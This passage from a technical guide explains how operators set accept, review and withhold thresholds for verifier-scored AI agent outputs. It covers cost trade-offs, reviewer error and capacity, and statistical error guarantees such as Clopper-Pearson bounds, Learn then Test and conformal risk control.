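The factors of 0.168 and 0.832 appear because λ₁ and λ₂ apply to the error rates among wrong traces and among correct traces, not to individual errors. Suppose a better model halves the base error rate to 8.4% and the operator leaves λ₁ at 1.344. Each wrong trace is now a larger share of all wrong traces, so its implied cost doubles from 8 reviews to 16, and the accept threshold rises from 0.875 to 0.938. If an error still costs $20, the threshold should have stayed at 0.875. An operator who works from costs per error has to recompute λ₁ as *bW*/*R* and λ₂ as (1 − *b*)*A*/*R* whenever the base error rate changes.

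### What miscalibration costs

The theorem assumes calibration at every score, but the verifier's raw scores in the running example (0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60) aren't calibrated at every score. If the operator still applies the thresholds of 0.875 and 0.5 to them, the system accepts band C and reviews band D. The total cost is then $2,210, which is $600 more than using the right cutoff with no reviewers. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when AI agents should hand a decision back to a person, derives the same accept threshold and proves, in its own model, that expected cost grows with the size of the miscalibration.

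An operator can avoid the formula by trying many thresholds on labelled traces and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) does this for a system that routes support tickets. The paper picks the lowest-cost threshold on a calibration split, then evaluates it once on test tickets. This search works even if the scores aren't probabilities, but the operator has to repeat it whenever a cost changes.

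The formula is hardest to apply when errors have very high costs, because the threshold then depends on small probabilities. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with a conventional classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon (above 18°C). It sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. The two kinds of prediction therefore need different thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, the system should send a "safe" prediction to review if its risk of error exceeds 1%, but a "warm" prediction only if its risk exceeds 33%.

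Yu and colleagues compared an estimate of that risk based only on the classifier's confidence with one that also used signals such as disagreement between models and distance from the training data. The combined estimate ranked errors slightly better (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31% and cost 0.567 per day instead of 0.416. It had to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 examples, of which about 98 were errors. The result shows that an estimate with a higher AUC can lead to higher costs, but not that confidence alone is always better, since the combined estimate beat it on six of 12 other classifiers.

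### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers release every correct trace but also pass a share *m* of the wrong ones. A review then costs *R* + *mW*(1 − *p*), and the thresholds become

accept threshold = 1 − *R*/(*W*(1 − *m*)), abstain threshold = (*R* + *mW*)/(*A* + *mW*)

If reviewers pass 10% of wrong traces, the accept threshold in the example falls from 0.875 to 0.861, and the abstain threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.643. The abstain threshold moves much further because low-scoring traces are the most likely to be wrong, so reviewers pass more errors among them.

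Each band still gets the same action, but the 6 wrong traces that get through review cost another $120, bringing the total to $1,530. Review now saves only $80 compared with having no reviewers. If the reviewers also reject 10% of correct traces, the total is $1,600 and the saving is $10. If they reject no correct traces but miss more than one in six wrong ones, the operator should withhold band C and use no reviewers.

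Reviewers can make a system less accurate. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a group of cases to review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on *those cases*. In their test, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%. The break-even point is this high because, under the test's costs, even fairly safe predictions go to review, and the model is usually right about those.

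### How much of a system's reliability comes from its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together. If a system accepts a share *c* of cases, a share *a* of those are right, and reviewers resolve a share *h* of the remainder correctly, then

reliability = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

In this framework, a reviewer can correct an answer or block it, and the operator looks for the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews.

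Chatrath and colleagues set confidence thresholds for 16 AI agents auditing 750 clinical cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent had to find the evidence in the patient's record, give one of four verdicts and state its confidence. With a reliability target of 76%, they chose a threshold for each agent on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

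GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting the target required reviewing 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence scores separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did (AUC 0.681 against 0.601).

But Chatrath and colleagues only assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly; no one reviewed any cases in the study. That assumption accounts for 35 percentage points (0.392 × 0.9) of GPT-5.4's estimated 82.8% reliability. If reviewers resolved only 70% correctly, GPT-5.4's reliability under the same formula would be about 75%, below the target, while Sonnet 5's would still reach about 80%.

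The assumption also limits overall accuracy to 90%, which is what reviewing every case gives. Letting the agents handle some cases alone could only lower it, because they were right on less than 90% of those cases at every threshold tested. To reach a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. A target above 90% would have needed better reviewers or a better agent.

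Chatrath and colleagues therefore report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still pass their statistical test. This rate was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so Luna's result depends almost entirely on the reviewers being as good as assumed. An operator can compare such a figure with its own reviewers' success rate, which should be measured on cases that the policy would send to review because these are usually harder than average.

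The form of the confidence score also affected how much review was needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values across all its cases. None of the available thresholds met the selection rule, so the policy sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. This was because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than the target required.

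### Finding out which reviewers are reliable

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied reviewers at Docyt, the accounting software company where they work. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 checks of a model's categories for financial transactions. They confirmed the model's category in 71% of checks and corrected it in the rest. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as sound if no other reviewer later overturned it.

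The first score measured only reviewers' behaviour, giving credit for a moderate pace, consistency and rarely revising their own decisions. Among reviewers who rarely revised their decisions, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%, but the second group scored higher (76.2 against 70.1). An operator who judged these reviewers by how decisive they seemed would have preferred the less reliable group.

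The size of that gap needs caution because Sinha and Pandey split the groups by survival rate, at 85%, which made some gap inevitable. Survival was also above 98% at every level of experience, which suggests the poor group made only a small share of all corrections. A correction can also survive because nobody looked at it again, or because the next reviewer shared the same misunderstanding. A more direct way to estimate *m* is to slip traces already known to be wrong into the review queue and count how many get through.

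In the same study, Sinha and Pandey tested a way to choose transactions for review. They trained a separate model to predict whether a reviewer would confirm each answer, using the original model's confidence and the past confirmation rates for that vendor, category and business. They then simulated sending the lowest-scoring 20% of transactions to people. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of those transactions.

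That result covers only the reviewed transactions. The other 80% still contained 29.1% of all the corrections, an error rate of about 9.5% among the automatically accepted answers. Routing by the original model's raw confidence would have left 36.3% of the corrections there, an error rate of about 11.8%. The better score helps, but many errors will get past any score when reviewers can see only a fifth of the transactions and about a quarter of all transactions need correcting.

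### When there are not enough reviewers

If reviewers are again perfect but can handle only 100 of the 200 traces in band C, the operator reviews 100 and withholds the other 100. Withholding a trace costs $3.50, compared with $2.50 for reviewing it, so the total rises from $1,410 to $1,510.

Each missing review slot costs the operator $1. This is the *shadow price* of review, the most the operator should pay above the normal $2.50 for one more review. Adding the two gives an effective price of $3.50, which puts the accept threshold at 0.825 and the abstain threshold at 0.70. The review band is now narrower at both ends, and band C sits exactly at the abstain threshold.

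With finely graded scores, an operator can raise the effective price until the number of traces between the two thresholds matches the number of available reviews. With only four bands, no price gives 100 reviews, because the rule reviews all 200 traces in band C just below $3.50 and none of them just above it. The operator has to set the price at $3.50 and pick 100 of those traces at random. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example where a person with perfect information is available for a limited number of cases, but optimising the price while ignoring this problem produces a rule that never sends that person any.

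Yu and colleagues prove that when reviews are limited, they should go first to the cases where a review saves the most, which are not necessarily the most error-prone. Suppose the reviewers are on salary and have time to spare, so another review costs nothing extra. A review then saves $3.50 in band C, $2.00 in band B, $1.50 in band D and $0.40 in band A. Band D has the most errors but comes third because withholding its traces is already cheap.

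*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm the error would do, what the review costs and whether a reviewer could fix the error. But in its benchmark, ranking by all these factors and ranking by risk alone nearly tied on exposure to wrong answers when 20% of outputs could be reviewed. The broader ranking did better on a second metric, but that advantage relied on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

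A fixed cap also doesn't account for timing. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes, limited capacity makes the cost of a referral depend on the current state of the system. A review that costs $2.50 when the reviewer is free costs more when it delays 50 others. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of content moderation, gives an extreme case in which posts arrive only early in the period and reviewers are available only late in it, after every post has expired. Average capacity looks adequate, but no policy can get any post reviewed in time. An operator with a fluctuating queue should therefore adjust the effective price, and with it both thresholds, as the length of the queue changes.

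### Putting a price on an error

The cost of a review is the easiest of the three to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), another study of content moderation, multiplies total review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. Three minutes at $50 an hour gives the $2.50 in the example. If users are waiting for the answer, the operator should add the cost of the delay.

Errors are harder to price. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the sum of money at which the organisation would be indifferent between suffering the error and receiving the cash. They illustrate this with medical diagnosis, using malpractice payouts:

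price of error = average payout × P(lawsuit | error) = average payout × P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit)/P(error)

They use an average payout of $500,000, a two-thirds chance that a lawsuit stems from a real error, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100 diagnoses. These figures give a cost of $333 per error, although their text gives about $1,000. If a review costs $10, the accept threshold would be 0.970 at $333 and 0.990 at $1,000, so the operator would tolerate three times as much error risk at the lower threshold. The rate of diagnostic errors is also a rough guess. At one error in 20 diagnoses, the cost per error would drop to $67.

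A more serious problem is that the calculation counts only what the provider pays out. Most patients harmed by a misdiagnosis never sue, so the figure omits their losses. A threshold based on it would minimise the provider's legal costs rather than harm to patients.

### Choosing thresholds without a reliable price

An operator who can't estimate a cost exactly can still check how much the thresholds depend on it. The following table varies the cost of a wrong answer in the running example and keeps the other two costs fixed. The last column shows what happens if the operator keeps the thresholds set for a cost of $20.

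| Cost of a wrong answer | Accept threshold | Accepted / reviewed / withheld | Lowest total cost | Cost with the $20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.500 | 900 / 0 / 100 | $640 | $840 |
| $10 | 0.750 | 700 / 200 / 100 | $1,030 | $1,030 |
| $20 | 0.875 | 700 / 200 / 100 | $1,410 | $1,410 |
| $50 | 0.950 | 400 / 500 / 100 | $1,800 | $2,550 |
| $200 | 0.988 | 0 / 900 / 100 | $2,400 | $8,250 |

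The best action for each band is the same at any price from about $8.33 to $25, so an operator who is sure the true price lies in that range doesn't need to know it exactly. If it could lie outside the range, underestimating it costs more than overestimating it. Assuming $20 when the true price is $50 loses $750 per thousand traces, compared with $150 for assuming $50 when it is $20.

Several of the studies make similar checks. The ticket-routing study chooses a new threshold for each set of costs it considers, and Yu and colleagues vary the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 because their figure of 100 is only illustrative. Zellinger and Thomson recommend such tables when prices are uncertain, and note that the best choice is often stable over a wide range. In their tests on hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth their extra running cost once a mistake cost more than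 one cent, assuming that waiting for an answer cost nothing.

An operator who has to choose a verifier before knowing the costs can use a score from Subramani and colleagues that averages the verifier's usefulness over every possible cost ratio. A verifier can score high on this scale without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75, while a perfect confidence estimate scores 1.

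The other option is to set an error target and accept as many traces as it allows. Chatrath and colleagues do this with reliability. The operator doesn't have to put a price on an error, but the target still implies one. In the running example, an operator with a 5% target for selective error stops partway through band B, where 10% of the traces are wrong. An operator using the cost rule would stop there if a wrong answer cost as much as ten reviews, or $25. The 5% target is too loose if an error costs thousands of dollars, and it wastes reviewers' time if an error costs $5.

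## Choosing a threshold with a proven error bound

An operator with a 5% target for selective error can find a cutoff that meets it on the calibration set by counting errors. In the running example, that cutoff accepts 640 traces, of which 32 are wrong. But the target applies to future traces, and a cutoff chosen this way will miss it about half the time.

Suppose the scores are finely graded and the true selective error rises steadily as the operator lowers the cutoff. At some cutoff, the true error is exactly 5%. In about half of calibration sets, the observed error at that cutoff will be 5% or less. The operator chooses the lowest cutoff with an observed error of 5% or less, so in those cases the chosen cutoff is this one or lower, and the true error is 5% or more.

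A cutoff with a true error of 6% lets through 42 wrong traces in 700 on average, but a sample of 700 has a 15% chance of containing 35 or fewer, which would make the cutoff appear to meet the 5% target. Trying more cutoffs can only increase the chance that at least one bad one passes, although the individual chances don't add up because the accepted sets overlap. The same problem arises when an operator compares several verifiers on the same labels and keeps the best.

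### The target and the failure allowance

A proven bound has two settings. The target α is the highest selective error the operator will tolerate, and δ is the allowance for an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, selective error is at most α:

P(*R*(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here λ̂ is the threshold that the procedure picks and *R*(λ̂) is its true selective error. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. If many operators each labelled their own sample and used the same procedure with δ = 5%, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose true selective error exceeds the target. A procedure may also return no threshold. The operator then accepts nothing, which counts as meeting the target.

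The bound applies to the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a single batch can exceed it. If the true selective error is exactly 5%, about 13% of batches of 100 accepted traces will contain eight or more wrong ones.

### The exact binomial limit

If the operator fixes one cutoff in advance and the traces are independent, the number of wrong traces among *k* accepted ones follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a biased coin. The *Clopper-Pearson upper limit*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, is the error rate *U* at which a count as low as the observed *e* would have probability exactly δ:

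Σ C(*k*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*k* − *i*) = δ, summing over *i* from 0 to *e*

For 38 errors in 700 accepted traces and δ = 5%, the limit is 7.1%. If the true error rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would contain 38 or fewer errors. For 4 errors in 70 traces, the observed rate is nearly the same (5.7% against 5.4%), but the limit is 12.6% because the sample is smaller.

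An operator who wants to choose among several cutoffs has to correct for the choice. *Certified by Abstention* does it as follows:

1. Fix up to 20 candidate sizes for the accepted set before looking at the labels.
2. Sort the calibration traces from highest score to lowest.
3. For each size *k*, count the wrong traces among the *k* − 1 that score above the *k*-th trace.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson limit for that count, using δ/*G* in place of δ, where *G* is the number of sizes.
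5. Keep the largest size whose limit is at most α, and accept future traces that score above its *k*-th trace. If no size passes, accept nothing.

The count leaves out the *k*-th trace because its score sets the cutoff. Given that score, the traces above it are a random sample of all traces that score higher, as the binomial calculation requires. The traces must also be independent, so the study uses only one trace per problem at a time.

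Dividing δ by *G* is called the Bonferroni correction. Each cutoff has at most a δ/*G* chance of wrongly passing, so the chance that at least one of the *G* cutoffs wrongly passes is at most δ, however closely their counts are related.

In the running example, the four score bands allow four cutoffs. With δ = 5%, each is tested at 1.25%:

| Bands accepted | Wrong / accepted | Observed error | Limit if this were the only cutoff | Limit as one of four |
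|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/400 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| A, B | 38/700 | 5.4% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| A, B, C | 98/900 | 10.9% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| A, B, C, D | 168/1,000 | 16.8% | 18.9% | 19.6% |

For a 5% target, only band A passes, so coverage is 40%, down from the 64% found by counting. With finer scores, the operator could keep part of band B. For an 8% target, bands A and B pass together. For a 7.5% target, they fail, but they would pass if the operator had tested only that cutoff instead of four. With 20 cutoffs, the limit for bands A and B would be 8.3%.

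The correction is more conservative than necessary. In simulations where the true error was known, the procedure in *Certified by Abstention* exceeded its target error rate in at most 0.3% of calibration sets, although up to 10% was allowed. Part of that gap comes from calibration sets for which the procedure returned no threshold.

### Bounds for partly wrong outputs

For labels that are simply right or wrong, other formulas give lower coverage than the Clopper-Pearson limit. For 38 errors in 700, Clopper-Pearson gives a limit of 7.1%, compared with 9.0% for the Bernstein bound, which takes the variance of the losses into account, and 10.6% for the Hoeffding bound that Kotte uses. *Certified by Abstention* compared three bounds on 21 pairings of a small open model with a verifier signal, with the target set at the model's base error rate. Mean coverage was 21% with Clopper-Pearson, 16% with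 a hybrid of the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities, and 9% with a betting method.

The looser bounds are useful when outputs can be partly wrong, because the losses are then fractions and their sum isn't binomial. Kotte's betting method starts with a capital of 1 and goes through the accepted outputs, each time staking part of the capital on the next loss being below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the capital can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So when δ is 5%, a capital of 20 is enough to conclude that the true average loss is below α.

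Kotte applied all three methods to 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or less. Hoeffding certified a threshold in 51 of them, Bernstein in 72 and betting in 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes beat Bernstein. Most of the combinations failed under every method, largely because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. (Kotte calls all of this "conformal risk control", a name that usually refers to a different guarantee, described below.)

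### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction treats every cutoff as equally likely to pass, although an operator usually knows that strict cutoffs are safer than loose ones. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses this knowledge. For each cutoff, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate is above α. The cutoff's *p-value* is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error count this low if that hypothesis were true. For right-or-wrong labels, it is the binomial probability of at most that many errors when the true error rate is exactly α.

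In *fixed-sequence testing*, the operator lists the cutoffs in order before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest. The operator then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one whose p-value exceeds δ. Any cutoff that passed is safe to use.

For a 7.5% target in the running example, band A passes easily. Bands A and B together have a p-value of about 0.019, which is below 0.05, so they pass too. Adding band C raises the observed error to 10.9%, so the third test fails and testing stops. The operator gets 70% coverage. With a Bonferroni correction, the p-value threshold would have been 0.0125, so only band A would have passed and coverage would have been 40%.

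No correction for multiple testing is needed, because the procedure can't certify any cutoff whose true error is above α without certifying the first such cutoff in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the error doesn't rise steadily along the list, though the operator loses some coverage if a later cutoff is safer than the one where the sequence stopped. The method therefore works for selective error, which can rise when the threshold does.

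The proof requires the list of cutoffs and its order to be fixed without the calibration data. Otherwise "the first bad cutoff" would depend on which counts happened to be low. The proof therefore doesn't cover the shortcut of starting at the first cutoff that passes. In *Certified by Abstention*, this shortcut raised mean coverage from 21% to 43%. In simulations, it missed the target in at most 8% of calibration sets, within the 10% allowance. It may be harmless in practice, but there is no guarantee from this study that it would be for other verifiers.

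An operator can set the list of cutoffs in several ways. Kotte uses 200 evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1 and skips any that accept fewer than 20 outputs. *Certified by Abstention* takes its cutoffs from the verifier's scores on training problems, at the levels that would accept the top 2%, 4% and so on up to 100%. The starting point also matters, because a sequence that starts at a cutoff accepting only a handful of traces fails immediately, even if none of them is wrong. With a suitable start, the fixed sequence had higher mean coverage than Bonferroni on all 21 pairings. At a target of three quarters of the base error rate, average coverage over the pairings rose from 5% to 16%. The tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, each with its own share of δ, for cases where it is hard to guess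 where the safe cutoffs lie.

The framework can handle several requirements at once, so an operator can use it to set the accept and abstain thresholds together. Each entry on the list is then a pair of thresholds, which must pass a separate test for each requirement. Suppose the operator wants selective error to be at most 5% and also wants to withhold at most 5% of correct traces. The first pair on the list accepts band A, reviews B and C, and withholds D. Its limit for selective error is 3.6%. It withholds 30 of the 832 correct traces, which gives a limit of 4.9% for the share withheld. The pair therefore meets both requirements at δ = 5%, though it sends half of all traces to review.

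### Conformal risk control

The methods so far limit the chance of ending up with a bad threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, instead limits the average loss on the next case. Each case has a loss that depends on the threshold, never exceeds a known maximum *B* and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. With *n* calibration cases, the method picks the least strict threshold for which

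(total calibration loss + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

For traces, the loss is 1 if the operator accepts a wrong trace and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the accepted-and-wrong rate, and *B* is 1. In the running example with α = 5%, the number of wrong traces accepted plus one must be at most 0.05 × 1,001, which allows 49 errors. The operator can accept all of bands A and B, which contain 38 errors, and about 37 traces from band C. The guarantee lowers coverage only slightly, from 74% with simple counting to 73.7%.

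The extra *B* stands for the new trace, whose label is unknown. Suppose the operator knew the label and set the threshold so that the average loss over all *n* + 1 traces was at most α. Under exchangeability, the new trace is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The real operator doesn't know the label, so they count the new trace as a full error. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

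The argument requires exchangeability but not independence, and it needs no correction for the number of cutoffs. But the guarantee is weaker. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it as an average over both the calibration data and the new case. A 5% average would allow half of all calibration sets to yield a threshold with a 10% accepted-and-wrong rate, as long as the other half yielded 0%.

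The paper that introduced the method includes a test on a model that marks polyps in medical images. The model was calibrated on 1,000 images to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many splits must have exceeded 10%, partly because each test set was a sample.

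More recent papers extend the method. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that the algorithm is stable if the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Stable roughly means that leaving out one case does little harm. The second shows that stability is enough for the guarantee, so other stable algorithms can have one too. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid procedure of this kind.

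### Why the bound does not carry over to selective error

To work out how often accepted traces are wrong from the accepted-and-wrong rate, the operator also needs to know the coverage. If the operator accepts 300 of 1,000 traces and 50 of those 300 are wrong, the accepted-and-wrong rate is 5% (50/1,000), but the selective error is 16.7% (50/300). At lower coverage, the same bound on the accepted-and-wrong rate allows a larger share of the answers users see to be wrong.

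The operator can't simply use selective error as the loss, because it is divided by the number of accepted outputs and can rise as a stricter threshold reduces that number. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise in this way, the expected loss at the chosen threshold can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

Adjusting the target for coverage doesn't fully solve the problem either. An operator who wants 5% selective error and expects 70% coverage might set the accepted-and-wrong target at 3.5%. In the running example, this target allows 34 errors, so the operator accepts band A and 260 traces from band B. Coverage is then 66% instead of the expected 70%, and selective error is 5.2%. The operator could lower the target and try again, but that would tune it on the calibration data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

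Conformal risk control can, however, bound the false-accept rate. The operator applies the same rule to only the wrong calibration traces, because a new wrong trace is exchangeable with them. With 168 wrong traces and a 5% target, the number accepted plus one must be at most 0.05 × 169 = 8.45, so the operator can accept at most seven wrong traces. Band A contains eight, so the operator can accept only about seven eighths of the band, which gives 35% coverage.

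### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, developed by Jin and Candès in 2023, handles the changing denominator by looking at a whole batch of new traces. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, describe the method and extend it. Each new trace gets a p-value from the calibration traces that are known to be wrong:

*p* = (1 + number of wrong calibration traces that score at least as high)/(*n* + 1)

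A low *p* means that few wrong traces look as good as this one. Accepting every trace with *p* ≤ α would give the same decisions as conformal risk control, so it would bound only the accepted-and-wrong rate. To bound the share of errors among accepted traces, the operator uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for screening many hypotheses at once. For a batch of *m* traces, they sort the p-values from lowest to highest, find the largest *r* for which the *r*-th value is at most α*r*/*m*, and accept the *r* traces with the lowest p-values.

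The p-value at the cutoff estimates the accepted-and-wrong rate, so dividing it by the coverage in the batch (*r*/*m*) estimates selective error. For a batch of 1,000 new traces that fall into the four bands in the same proportions as the calibration set, the figures are:

| Bands accepted | Highest p-value | Share of batch accepted | p-value ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009 | 40% | 2.2% |
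| A, B | 0.039 | 70% | 5.6% |
| A, B, C | 0.099 | 90% | 11.0% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.169 | 100% | 16.9% |

With a 6% target, the operator accepts bands A and B. The Clopper-Pearson procedure with four cutoffs would accept only band A, because it limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. Conformal selection limits only the expected share of errors, averaged over calibration sets and batches.

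Studies differ on the denominator of the p-value. *Certified by Abstention* divides by the number of wrong calibration traces plus one, here 169, while Bai and Jin divide by 1,001. Both versions are valid, but the smaller denominator is much stricter when most traces are correct. In the example, it raises band A's p-value from 0.009 to 0.053, so the operator cannot accept anything at a 6% target. This in effect lowers the target to 6% times the base error rate, or about 1%. *Certified by Abstention* reports that conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of its trials, and the stricter denominator is probably part of the reason.

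The method has two drawbacks. It needs a batch, because whether a trace is accepted depends on how the others scored. A chatbot that must answer each user immediately has a batch of one, so the method only bounds the accepted-and-wrong rate. The average also counts a batch with no accepted traces as having zero error. If the method accepts traces in only one batch out of ten, a 5% bound would allow half of the accepted traces in that batch to be wrong.

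### Two kinds of deployment risk

Bai and Jin extend conformal selection from right-or-wrong labels to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of findings that an AI-written radiology report gets wrong. They define two risks:

- *Marginal deployment risk* is the expected loss per case, counting withheld cases as zero. For right-or-wrong labels, it is the accepted-and-wrong rate.
- *Selective deployment risk* is the expected average loss per accepted case in a batch. For right-or-wrong labels, it is the quantity that conformal selection bounds.

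Marginal risk suits an operator with a fixed limit on total harm. A 5% bound over 1,000 cases keeps the expected total loss to at most 50, but all of that loss may come from a few risky cases. Selective risk suits an operator who wants the accepted outputs to be good on average, however many there are.

The method gives each new case an *e-value*, a non-negative number *E* built so that the expected value of the loss times *E* is at most 1. *E* can therefore be large only for cases whose loss is usually small. To bound marginal risk, the operator accepts cases with *E* ≥ 1/α. Each accepted case has α*E* ≥ 1, so its loss is at most α*E* times the loss, and the expected value of that product is at most α. For selective risk, the operator applies a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the e-values.

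For marginal risk, the operator can skip computing the e-values. Instead, the operator adds up the losses of the calibration cases that the verifier rates at least as safe as the new case, adds 1, divides by *n* + 1, and accepts the new case if the result is at most α. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 5%, the losses can total up to 49, which could mean 49 completely wrong outputs or 196 outputs that are each a quarter wrong.

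The best ranking can differ between the two risks if some outputs are more valuable than others. Bai and Jin prove that, with enough data, the best ranking for marginal risk is by expected loss divided by value, lowest first. For selective risk, α is subtracted from the expected loss before dividing. Suppose α is 5%, report A has an expected loss of 10% and a value of 1, and report B has an expected loss of 18% and a value of 2. B ranks ahead of A under marginal risk (0.09 against 0.10) but behind it under selective risk (0.065 against 0.05), because accepting B raises the average loss more per unit of value. In their tests on real data, the choice of ranking made little difference.

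One of those tests used chest X-ray reports written by a fine-tuned model. The loss was a weighted count of disagreements with a radiologist's report across 14 possible findings. With only 100 calibration reports, both risks stayed within their limits when averaged over 100 random splits. In simulations, the method accepted far more cases than thresholds based on general-purpose concentration inequalities. That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because those inequalities are loose and their guarantee holds with high probability, while the new method's holds on average. Kotte's betting bound would have been a harder comparison.

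### Returning several candidate answers

Some systems can give a set of answers when they aren't sure of one, such as "A or C" on a multiple-choice question. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines this with abstention. The method uses one threshold to choose which cases to accept and a second to set how many answers to include for each accepted case. It adjusts the second threshold to expand the sets until the expected loss on accepted cases is at most α. The loss might be 1 if the right answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise.

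Choosing which cases to accept can break exchangeability. Setting the first threshold from the calibration cases alone treats the new case differently from them, so the accepted cases are no longer exchangeable. Xu and colleagues instead compute the first threshold from the confidence scores of all *n* + 1 cases, including the new one. This is possible because the step needs no labels. They prove that the accepted cases then remain exchangeable, so ordinary conformal risk control works on them. For a target of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 accepted calibration cases, or 19 when the target is 5%.

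This version has to recompute the thresholds for every new case. A faster version reuses thresholds from the calibration set, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than exactly on average. The two versions performed almost identically on two benchmark data sets, though the faster one was slightly more cautious.

Neither version bounds the error of a single answer. The second threshold lowers the loss by adding candidates. An operator who must return exactly one answer can't do that, and can reduce the error only by accepting fewer cases.

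### Choosing a guarantee

An operator who sets one threshold and uses it for months depends on a single draw of the calibration set. An unlucky draw affects every later answer, so a high-probability bound is the better fit. A bound that holds only on average is easier to accept when the operator recalibrates often with fresh labels, because good and bad draws then tend to balance out.

| Method | What it bounds | Kind of guarantee | Main assumptions | When to choose it |
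|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson with Bonferroni | Selective error | High probability | Independent traces, right-or-wrong labels, candidate set sizes fixed in advance | One threshold for long use, few cutoffs to compare |
| Learn-then-Test with a fixed sequence | Selective error or other error rates, singly or together | High probability | Independent traces, cutoffs and their order fixed without calibration data | Many cutoffs, or two thresholds with separate targets |
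| Conformal risk control | Accepted-and-wrong rate, or false-accept rate if calibrated on wrong traces only | On average | Exchangeable traces, loss that never rises with a stricter threshold | A budget for total errors, frequent recalibration |
| Conformal selection | Expected share of errors among accepted traces in a batch | On average | Exchangeable calibration and new traces, right-or-wrong labels | Outputs that can wait to be judged in batches |
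| Bai and Jin's e-value method | Marginal or selective deployment risk | On average | Exchangeable cases, loss between 0 and 1 | Outputs that can be partly wrong |
| Selective conformal risk control | Loss of answer sets among accepted cases | On average, or high probability in the faster version | Exchangeable cases, loss that never rises as the set grows | Systems that can return several candidate answers |

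## How many labels a proven bound needs

With too few labels, an operator may get no threshold. If the calibration set in the running example had 100 traces instead of 1,000, band A would hold about 40 of them. Even if all 40 were correct, the upper limit on selective error would be 7.2% (at δ = 5%, with a single cutoff), so the operator could not certify a 5% target.

A *certificate* is a threshold with a proven bound on its error rate. A procedure *fires* when it returns a certificate, and its *firing probability* is how often this happens over random draws of the calibration set.

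### The smallest accepted set that can pass

Arjun Balaji derives the minimum in *Certified by Abstention*, a single-author preprint from October 2026. Suppose a cutoff accepts *m* calibration traces and none of them is wrong. If the true selective error were α, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − α)^*m*. The Clopper-Pearson test passes only if this chance is at most δ/*G*, where *G* is the number of candidate cutoffs. Solving for *m* gives

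*m* ≥ log(*G*/δ) / −log(1 − α), rounded up

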